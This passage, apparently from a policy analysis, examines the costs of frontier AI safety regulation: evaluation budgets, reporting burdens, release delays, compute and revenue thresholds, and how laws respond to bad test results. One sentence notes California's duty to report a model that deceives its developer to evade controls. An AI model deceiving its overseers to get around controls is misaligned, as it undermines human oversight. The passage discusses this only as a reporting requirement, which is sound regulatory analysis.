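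The sum is a planned investment, not a fee, and Accenture expects to put in as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic's share need not all go to Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the agreement is non-exclusive and that Anthropic intended to name other evaluators within weeks. Some news reports made the plan sound firmer than it was. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*, for example, describes the companies as "committing" the money.

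The American Conservative is right that Anthropic will pay Accenture. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly for now, although it thinks pooled or government money should pay for evaluation in the long term. We can't tell from the $1 billion how large Anthropic's payments will be.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, test their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic with about as much access as an employee has. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This work combines testing with a continuous audit, so part of its cost should depend on how many people and decisions the evaluators have to follow.

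If the cost of the evaluation plan is spread evenly, Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so its share of the plan equals about 0.5 per cent of its computing bill. But $200 million is more than the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year, and nearly as much as Z.ai's $216 million. Denain and Wu took both figures from documents the companies filed before selling shares. A law requiring every developer to match Anthropic's spending on evaluation would be ruinous for companies of that size.

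No law requires anything like it, and a small developer would need far fewer embedded evaluators. Ten evaluators at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 3.5 per cent of MiniMax's spending on research computing. Accenture also plans to work with other developers, so a newcomer may be able to hire, at whatever price Accenture sets, evaluators whose training this investment partly funded.

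### What a rule adds

A law is responsible only for the costs that a developer would not have paid without it:

added cost = cost of required work − cost of the part the developer would do anyway.

In the invented budget, an incumbent that already tests its models might need to add only the legal work and the audit, at $1.6 million. A newcomer that had planned no safety testing would have to add the full $5 million, plus computing. It would have to raise that money, while the incumbent's customers already pay for its testing. Under Stigler's definition, this would not be a barrier to entry, because both firms pay the same total.

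This comparison assumes that the law requires the same work of both companies. The EU AI Act comes closer to doing that than the American state laws do.

Subtracting the cost of voluntary work can also make a rule look cheaper than it is. Companies may test partly because they expect regulation, or because they hope testing will persuade governments not to regulate them. CNA described the Accenture agreement as a response to growing pressure from regulators, companies and researchers. If some of the $200 million a year is a response to a possible law, that possibility already has a cost, even though no statute mentions the agreement.

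A legal requirement also prevents a developer from cutting its testing budget in a bad year, as it could if testing were voluntary. A rule that adds nothing to Anthropic's costs in 2026 might therefore add a great deal in 2029 if its revenue fell. But preventing such cuts is part of the purpose of a safety law, because the companies most tempted to make them are also the most important to cover.

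### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The cost of disclosure is easier to estimate than that of testing because the US Commerce Department published an estimate for its 2024 reporting rule, which it never finalised. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the department each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The owner of a very large computing cluster would do the same. The department would reply with detailed questions on the subjects listed in President Biden's order.

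The company would have 30 days to answer, another 14 days to fix any incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to any requests for clarification. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The department expected all this to take the affected companies 5,000 hours a year in total. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". With 15 companies, the average would be 333 hours each, or about two months of full-time work for one person, and with five it would be 1,000 hours.

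Industry groups said this estimate was far too low. CCIA, a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and for 60 days to answer questions. SIIA also said the quarterly reports would take its members considerably longer than the department thought. Neither association gave a figure, although their members were well placed to estimate one.

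Even if the estimate of hours were ten times too low, the cost would be small compared with training. At Rinehart's $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000. Ten times as many hours would cost $670,000, which is just under 1 per cent of a $70 million run and 0.13 per cent of a $500 million run. Even if one company had to do all 5,000 hours itself, it would pay $1 million.

SIIA was also concerned about start-ups. The department had certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, reasoning that small companies don't have access to so much computing. Under the official standard it cited, a small business can have up to $47 million in yearly revenue. A new developer with hardly any sales could meet that standard and still have raised enough from investors to train a model above the threshold, so the department was too quick to assume that no small business would be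 affected. But a company that can pay for such a run can also afford $67,000, and businesses that merely use AI would have had nothing to report.

The associations' argument about secrecy was stronger. The reports would have described unreleased models, future training plans and security measures, and the department wanted companies to start the process by email. Both associations asked for a safer system and for clarity on whether the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of information held by government. A leak could reveal a company's training plans to competitors or help thieves steal its model weights. Either could cost the company more than years of paperwork, and an estimate of compliance hours doesn't include that risk.

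### What a training run costs in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, cost $490 million. The run used about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which works out at about $2 per chip-hour. The estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on information about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up.

A year later, the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the inflation-adjusted costs in Epoch AI's database. That is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the cost of the largest runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Grok 4 would have cost nearly $1.2 billion by mid-2026. Either spending on single runs has since grown more slowly, or some companies have trained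 more expensive models without revealing enough for anyone to estimate the cost.

All these figures cover only the final run that produces the released model. A developer first pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on research computing over about a year. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for about $500 million of $5 billion, or 10 per cent. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai, or roughly $27 million, and 23 per cent at MiniMax, or roughly $32 million.

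A follower may be able to skip some of the experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu caution that three companies are too few to tell. Researchers' pay is a further expense, and it made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several leading models in Epoch AI's older study.

A company deciding whether to enter the market has to raise money for the full cost of development, so testing costs are better compared with that total. At OpenAI's ratio, a $500 million final run implies $5 billion of research computing. Comparing testing costs with the final run alone can therefore overstate their size relative to the project by a factor of up to ten.

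The largest developers now spend far more than that in a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion computing bill, about two thirds, on training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the same share applied to the third quarter's annual rate of $40 billion, Anthropic would spend about $26 billion a year on these uses. Alexander's $25 billion for a training run is therefore close to a leading developer's whole yearly budget for research computing.

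### Is the bill fixed or proportional?

The first three rows of this table treat the cost of testing as fixed, as the earlier comparison did. The last row takes the $5 million budget and adds a computing cost equal to 0.3 per cent of the cost of the training run.

| Test bill | $70 million run | $500 million run | $5 billion run | $25 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $235,000 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
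| $25 million | 36% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $250 million | 357% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| $5 million plus 0.3% of the run | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

If a is the fixed part of the bill, b the proportional part and C the cost of the run, the share is

a ÷ C + b.

With these numbers, the first term is larger than the second for runs that cost less than about $1.7 billion, and smaller for runs that cost more. The developer with the smallest run in the table pays a share of its training cost more than twenty times as large as the developer with the largest. Critics are therefore right that testing is a greater burden for small developers, though it is a small expense for anyone training at today's frontier, as defenders say. The earlier newcomer with a $1 billion run would still enter, because it would pay $8 million and keep $42 million of its expected $50 million profit.

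The very high percentages in the left-hand column describe companies that are unlikely to exist, because nobody would choose to spend $250 million on testing a $70 million model. The developers with the largest testing budgets also have the largest training budgets. Anthropic's planned $200 million a year is near the third row, but its research computing is near the right-hand column, so its share is under 1 per cent.

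A law could break that link by holding small developers to the standards of large ones. If regulators took "state-of-the-art" methods in the EU AI Act to mean whatever the richest developer does, compliance would be much like a fixed cost, and that cost would rise whenever a leader such as Anthropic expanded its programme. Regulators could instead ask for the best methods suited to a model's likely dangers, so developers of weaker models could do less. California's approach has less of this problem because each large developer writes the framework it follows.

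Sharing would help small developers most with fixed costs. If a government or a nonprofit built a cyber range that ten companies could use, each would avoid most of the $1 million in the budget. The same would apply to a library of benchmarks, provided the owner kept the answers secret so that models couldn't train on them. Uplift trials are harder to share because each one tests a particular model, although two developers could share a control group.

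### The price of a 30-day wait

Testing takes time, and an approval rule would add more. The voluntary federal order of June 2026 limits early access to 30 days, which is a useful period for estimating the cost of delay.

An incumbent that delays a release loses revenue. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.5 billion every 30 days. Anthropic would not lose all of that by holding back a new model, because customers would keep paying for the old ones. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, a 30-day delay would cost about $550 million in sales. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar after paying to serve its customers. At that rate, the loss after those costs would be about $470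 million.

This is more than twice what Anthropic plans to spend on evaluation in a year and nearly half of its operating profit from April to June, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts at close to $1 billion.

The 10 per cent is an assumption, but Anthropic's growth offers a rough check. Revenue rose 45 per cent over the quarter, or about 13 per cent a month. If a wait delayed all of that growth by a month, revenue would be about 12 per cent lower. That estimate is probably too high, because not all growth comes from new models. Still, Mowshowitz considers 45 per cent poor quarterly growth for Anthropic and thinks its models had fallen behind competitors' in practical use, which suggests that some customers respond to which company's models are better.

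The loss is much smaller if the delay only postpones sales. If a model and its replacement both go on sale a month late, the model sells for just as long, and the developer loses mainly the use of its money for a month. On a $490 million run, at the 8.5 per cent interest that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's junior debt, that is about $3.5 million. Whether a delay costs closer to $3.5 million or $470 million depends on whether competitors move ahead in the meantime.

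During a delay, an entrant with no income uses up part of its funding. Suppose it has the same research computing budget as Z.ai, $216 million a year or $18 million a month. If computing makes up 60 per cent of its costs, roughly in line with Epoch AI's older study, it spends $30 million a month in all. A 30-day wait would then cost it $30 million, which is a twelfth of a year's funding and six times the $5 million test budget.

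Some of that spending would still be useful, because the researchers can start on the next model and the company may be able to use its chips for experiments. If half of the spending is useful, the wait costs $15 million. The entrant also needs enough money to last the extra month. A company whose money would run out a few weeks after its planned release would have to ask its investors for more before it had any customers.

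Counting the delay in the same way changes the result for the newcomer with the $1 billion run. If the $1 billion pays for a year of work, each month costs about $83 million. Losing a whole month would cost more than the company's expected profit of $50 million, so it would stay out of the market. If it could use 60 per cent of its staff and chips on the next model during the wait, it would lose about $33 million and still enter. A cheap test can therefore keep a company out if the results take long enough, even when every model passes.

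The incumbent loses much more in dollars than the entrant but can bear the loss more easily. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz, so $470 million is less than half of 1 per cent of that. The entrant loses 4 to 8 per cent of a year's funding.

Both calculations assume that the whole 30 days is extra. Tests that a developer runs during other work, such as fixing faults or preparing its servers, delay nothing. The added wait is

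max(0, days the rule requires − days the developer would have taken anyway).

An incumbent that already spends three weeks on checks between training and release would wait nine more days, which would cost about $140 million at the earlier rate. A newcomer that had planned to release at once would wait all 30 days. Evaluators who start work during training, as Accenture's are meant to, could shorten the wait for both.

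How much a month's delay matters also depends on how long a model stays ahead. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on a combined index of abilities, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October. A 30-day wait equals a quarter of the four-month lead and about 15 per cent of the lead in hacking. A lead over other closed models can be shorter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, put the company back in front at least until OpenAI's next models appear.

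If every leading developer has to wait 30 days before releasing a model, only competitors outside the law gain. A four-month lead over foreign open-weight models would shrink to three months if those competitors kept working at the same pace. If the wait applied only to an entrant that was four months behind the leaders, it would be five months behind when it released its model, and customers might by then expect a lower price.

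But followers sometimes depend on the leaders' models to catch up. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Denain and Wu recount that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A company that relies on distillation can't start until the leader's model is available, so delaying the leader would delay the follower too, and the lead would shrink by less than a month.

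## Which developers the thresholds cover

In the EU, the testing duties apply once training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever its developer earns. California and New York set their compute threshold ten times higher and apply the heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois follows the same template. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a pending federal bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, would add a tier of "very large frontier developers".

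| Rule or proposal | Line for the model | Line for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California and New York | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York, as first passed | 10^26 FLOP, or a distilled model that cost over $5 million in computing | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
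| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing | None |
| Carnegie proposal (2025) | None | For example, over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

New York's legislature first chose a spending test because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that this version also covered models distilled from larger ones, which California's law does not mention. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the law firm Wiley's alert on the act, the final definition of a frontier model refers only to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

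Under New York's law, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

The EU also has a lower threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer has documentation and copyright duties but no duty to test for systemic risk. If 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, 10^23 cost about $70,000, so this threshold covers quite small companies.

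Exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. As *Training Compute Thresholds* explains, a provider can try to show that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it.

### Who was above the lines at the end of 2026

Developers seldom publish FLOP totals, so most of these classifications rest on estimates, often based on costs. The leading developers are the easiest to classify. OpenAI's GPT-4 was already above the EU threshold, and the roughly $500 million the company spent on final training runs in 2024 would pay for 7 × 10^26 FLOP at $70 million per 10^26. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours on H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so if the chips averaged a third of that speed, the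 run used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

It is harder to tell which challengers the thresholds cover. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names the French developer Mistral alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as affected by the EU rules. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Neither fact proves that a Mistral model has passed 10^25 FLOP, because the rules and parts of the code also apply to smaller models.

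DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) consider this figure misleadingly low in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. At a rate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the reported cost would put V3 just below the EU line. Z.ai and MiniMax spent roughly $27 million and $32 million on final runs in a year. Even if each had spent the full amount on one model, that model would have reached only 4 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU line but below the American one.

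Xiaomi is an unusual case because it earns most of its money from phones and other hardware. Its revenue is already many times the $500 million threshold, so it would face the heavier American duties for its first model above 10^26 FLOP, even if that model had earned nothing.

| Developer | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | Almost certainly (estimate) | Yes |
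| xAI | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | Yes, counting affiliates |
| Mistral | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | V3 just below (estimate); later models unclear | V3 no (estimate); later models unclear | Unclear |
| Z.ai, MiniMax | Possibly (estimate) | Not on their earlier spending (estimate) | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The Commission treats foreign developers as covered if they offer models in the EU. On 29 August 2026, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set sent to developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security, and another sent to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission didn't name them. The copyright duties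 start at the lower threshold, so a company that received the second set doesn't necessarily have a model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Why a fixed compute line drifts

*Training Compute Thresholds*, the source of the $70 million figure, reports that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. If that continues, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run t years after 2024 is

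$70 million × 2^(−t ÷ 2.1).

| Year | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $70 million | $7 million |
| 2026 | $36 million | $3.6 million |
| 2028 | $19 million | $1.9 million |
| 2030 | $10 million | $1.0 million |
| 2032 | $5 million | $0.5 million |

A start-up with $20 million for its final training run could not have reached the American threshold in 2024 but would pass it in 2028. It would still be a substantial company, spending about $87 million on research computing in total if the final run took 23 per cent of that, as at MiniMax. By 2032, on the same assumption, a company whose final run just reached the threshold would be spending only about $22 million in total.

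The projection could be wrong by several years. It starts from an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. If the 2024 cost was $150 million, every figure in the table would be reached a little over two years later. The Grok 4 estimate implies a rental price of about $2 an hour in 2025, so the H100 hadn't become cheaper to rent, although newer chips may provide more computing power per dollar.

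*Certified Safe* projected that costs would fall much faster, to $1 million by 2028. Costs could fall that quickly only if algorithms improved and chips got cheaper. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, but they don't make 10^26 operations cheaper. Small companies should therefore become able to afford training runs above a fixed FLOP threshold more slowly than *Certified Safe* suggests.

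Frontier training compute also grows while a fixed threshold stays the same. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that frontier models in 2024 used 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and that this was growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring the range to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold, but on this projection all frontier models would exceed it by 2026.

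The EU's threshold has already fallen further behind the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

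Whether an update should raise or lower the threshold is unclear. Cheaper chips let more companies train a 10^25 FLOP model but don't change how dangerous such a model is, so raising the threshold to exempt those companies means accepting more risk. Better algorithms make a model trained with that much compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold just as more small developers are reaching it.

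One alternative is a threshold that rises automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would permanently exempt small developers, but it would also exempt a dangerous model as soon as somebody trained another with more than ten times as much compute. SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing. At the projected prices, $100 million buys 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and about 10^27 in 2030, so the bill's effective threshold would have risen without any action by a regulator.

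### Strong models below the line

Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 as its main example. OpenAI trained o1 through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

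Such models also do better when they run for longer before answering. A training threshold does not count that extra computing, because it happens each time somebody uses the model. The threshold also does not count the combined effect of a hundred small models working on one task.

*Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 1.5 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But the leading developers can apply the same methods to larger models, and some of the methods work better there. A newcomer that stays below the threshold is therefore more likely to match last year's frontier than to overtake this year's. This helps the newcomer compete, because it can sell a useful model without taking on the duties, but it is a safety flaw in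 the rule if last year's frontier was already dangerous.

### How to count training compute

Whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold can depend on what counts as training. The EU's recital includes synthetic data and fine-tuning, and California's statute adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only the main run, partly because later stages usually added about 1 per cent and seldom more than 14. That argument had weakened by 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that later stages make up 10 to 20 per cent of the total. If they make up 20 per cent, a main run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the total to 10^26.

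Casper and colleagues propose seven rules for the count to limit evasion. A developer would include all the computing and technical costs of the project, even for versions it discarded. It would leave out open models and data that others released for free, and any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers. The developer could use reasonable estimates but would have to produce an itemised, auditable report. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, either of which could trigger the duties. Regulators would update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

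The way compute is counted can decide whether a developer is covered. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for its final model, 2 × 10^25 for a larger "teacher" model whose answers it trains on, and 3 × 10^25 for versions it abandons. The project total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold, but the final run alone is well below it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends excluding abandoned versions and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues call this a loophole. They make a similar complaint about DeepSeek's $6 million figure, which left out the cost of the stronger model that helped train V3.

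A full count would put some newcomers over the threshold sooner, because a less experienced team probably discards more runs. The exemption for free resources would help keep newcomers under it, because a start-up that builds on another company's open-weight model would count only its own additions. To stop developers from hiding their own work this way, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in the six months before the project began. Because safety work is exempt, a developer can't cross the threshold merely by testing more.

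Separate triggers for cost and compute cover more developers than SB 1047's requirement that both conditions be met. A developer that buys expensive human-written data could have high costs and low compute, and one that generates its data by machine could have low costs and high compute. Casper and colleagues would cover both developers, whereas SB 1047 would have exempted them, with less risk of covering a small company by accident.

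In the EU, the Commission presumes that a company that fine-tunes a model takes over the duties attached to it if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use up to 10^26 FLOP before the presumption applies, thirty times as much as a company that can't find out or estimate it.

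A company that crosses this line takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expected hardly any current modifications to be that large. Even the lower figure amounts to about $2.3 million of computing at 2024 prices, far more than a typical start-up needs to adapt a model for legal or medical work.

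### Thresholds based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was far above that threshold, while the budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax were well below it, even with a generous allowance for staff.

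They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the methods for training models, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. Nobody would have to define a "new" model or decide whether failed runs count. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on everything it trains and uses. The rules could also address dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm.

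A more direct approach would be to cover any developer whose model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would reward developers for not looking for such abilities. A spending threshold avoids that problem because it covers developers before anyone knows the test results.

Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, this would be obvious. They have no good answer to the objection that very dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Their proposal would leave those developers to some other rule.

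The choice between a revenue threshold and a spending threshold matters most for a new company with rich investors. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has no sales. Under the California and New York laws it has only the basic duties, however capable its model, even though it could pay for a $5 million testing programme with less than half of 1 per cent of its yearly research budget. New York's original test would have given it the full duties if it had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and so would the Carnegie sample.

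A revenue threshold therefore exempts some companies that could afford to comply. It is practical, though, because companies already track their revenue and a start-up knows before the year begins whether the rules will cover it. Revenue is also a rough guide to how many people use a company's products. But a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it, especially if its developer uses it internally. If the aim is only to protect companies that can't afford to comply, a spending threshold works better.

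### Would developers stop just below a line?

*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. This is persuasive for large cuts but not for small ones. A developer that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by about a tenth to get under the EU threshold, and the model would be only slightly weaker. The whole run costs about $4 million at 2026 prices, so the cut would be worthwhile even if it avoided only part of the hypothetical $5 million test budget.

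A developer that had planned 10^26 FLOP would have to give up nine tenths of its compute to stay under the EU line, and would no longer be competing with the leaders. If the frontier grows fourfold a year, the share a leading developer would have to give up also grows every year. Any cluster of models just below the line is therefore likely to consist of smaller models from companies that aren't trying to lead. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear counting rules to stay under a line, which would set them back even less than training a slightly weaker model.

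Developers have less to gain by staying under the American thresholds. A start-up that stayed below 10^26 FLOP would avoid only the basic reports. A developer with $495 million in revenue could avoid the heavier duties for a year by turning away a little business, but if it were growing fast, it would soon have to give up more in sales than the duties would cost.

### Who could be kept out

Most AI start-ups adapt someone else's model or train a small one. None of these laws requires them to test for catastrophic risks, so the cost of testing can't directly keep them out of the market. Customers might still prefer a supplier with a published audit, as some websites seem to have done after the GDPR.

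EU rules would require a well-funded challenger to test its model, but the hypothetical compliance budget, including computing, is only 1.3 per cent of the cost of a $500 million run. In California and New York, the company would have only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, when customers' payments could help cover compliance. A long wait or a failed test is a more plausible obstacle for such a company than the cost of compliance.

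Small developers that train a model just above 10^25 FLOP and want to sell it in the EU are the most exposed to the cost. If the training run cost $4 million to $10 million, a $5 million testing programme would add 50 to 125 per cent to that cost. The developer might persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk or that cheaper tests are enough, or it could train a slightly smaller model. If none of these worked, the rule could keep it from releasing a model that is no longer near the frontier, and raising the EU threshold would solve the problem.

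A foreign laboratory can avoid EU duties by not offering its model in the EU. DeepSeek or Xiaomi would lose European customers but could continue to train and sell models in China. Mistral can't give up the European market so easily, so a poorly placed EU threshold could hurt a European challenger more than a Chinese one. The New York law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so training abroad doesn't exempt a foreign developer. But a state would find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no American office, and if that company had released its weights, New Yorkers could keep running the copies they had downloaded.

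## What has happened to models with bad safety results

A bad test result can cost a developer far more than the test itself, but only if the model then stays off the market. In 2026 several leading companies responded to bad results, mostly by choice and once because the US government intervened.

### What the law requires after a bad result

California leaves most of the response to bad safety results to the developer, which must follow its own framework, including the danger thresholds it has set. Nothing in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets an official block a release.

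A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model had crossed a threshold could apparently raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. It would not be allowed to lie about the risk, and customers, journalists and legislators could object, but only after the model was already on sale.

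Developers have to publish test results only when they release a model, so a company that shelves a model after a failed test doesn't have to tell the public about it. California's public records law doesn't cover the summaries that developers send the state about internal use. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The public may therefore learn little about a failed test, and the known cases probably overrepresent large companies whose decisions make the news.

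New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule in the RAISE Act of June 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which National Law Review and other summaries describe as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that the harm had to be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct and that nobody could reasonably have prevented it. The developer would have made the first judgement itself, without needing the state's approval. But a bad test result would have been useful evidence if the state sued, and the penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

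When Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, she objected in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the ban on unsafe releases and the yearly outside audit, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, so the ban may have been nominally in force for about a week.

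Hochul's objection has some merit, since "unreasonable risk" doesn't set a score for developers to aim for. But the replacement is no more specific about how dangerous a model has to be before its developer should hold it back.

The EU gives officials more power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request new safeguards if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any fixes the provider offers binding. The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A failed test in Europe therefore seems more likely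 to lead to negotiation over safeguards than to an immediate ban.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Under the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer identifies and analyses a model's risks and compares them with its own criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It has to go through this process before release, and Commitment 4 makes the decision to proceed depend on the outcome. Small companies may get simpler terms, such as fewer reports, but a start-up that signed the code would still have to deal with an unacceptable risk.

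### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

The clearest case of a government stopping a model in 2026 involved none of these laws. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but added safeguards that passed risky requests about hacking or biology to weaker models. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

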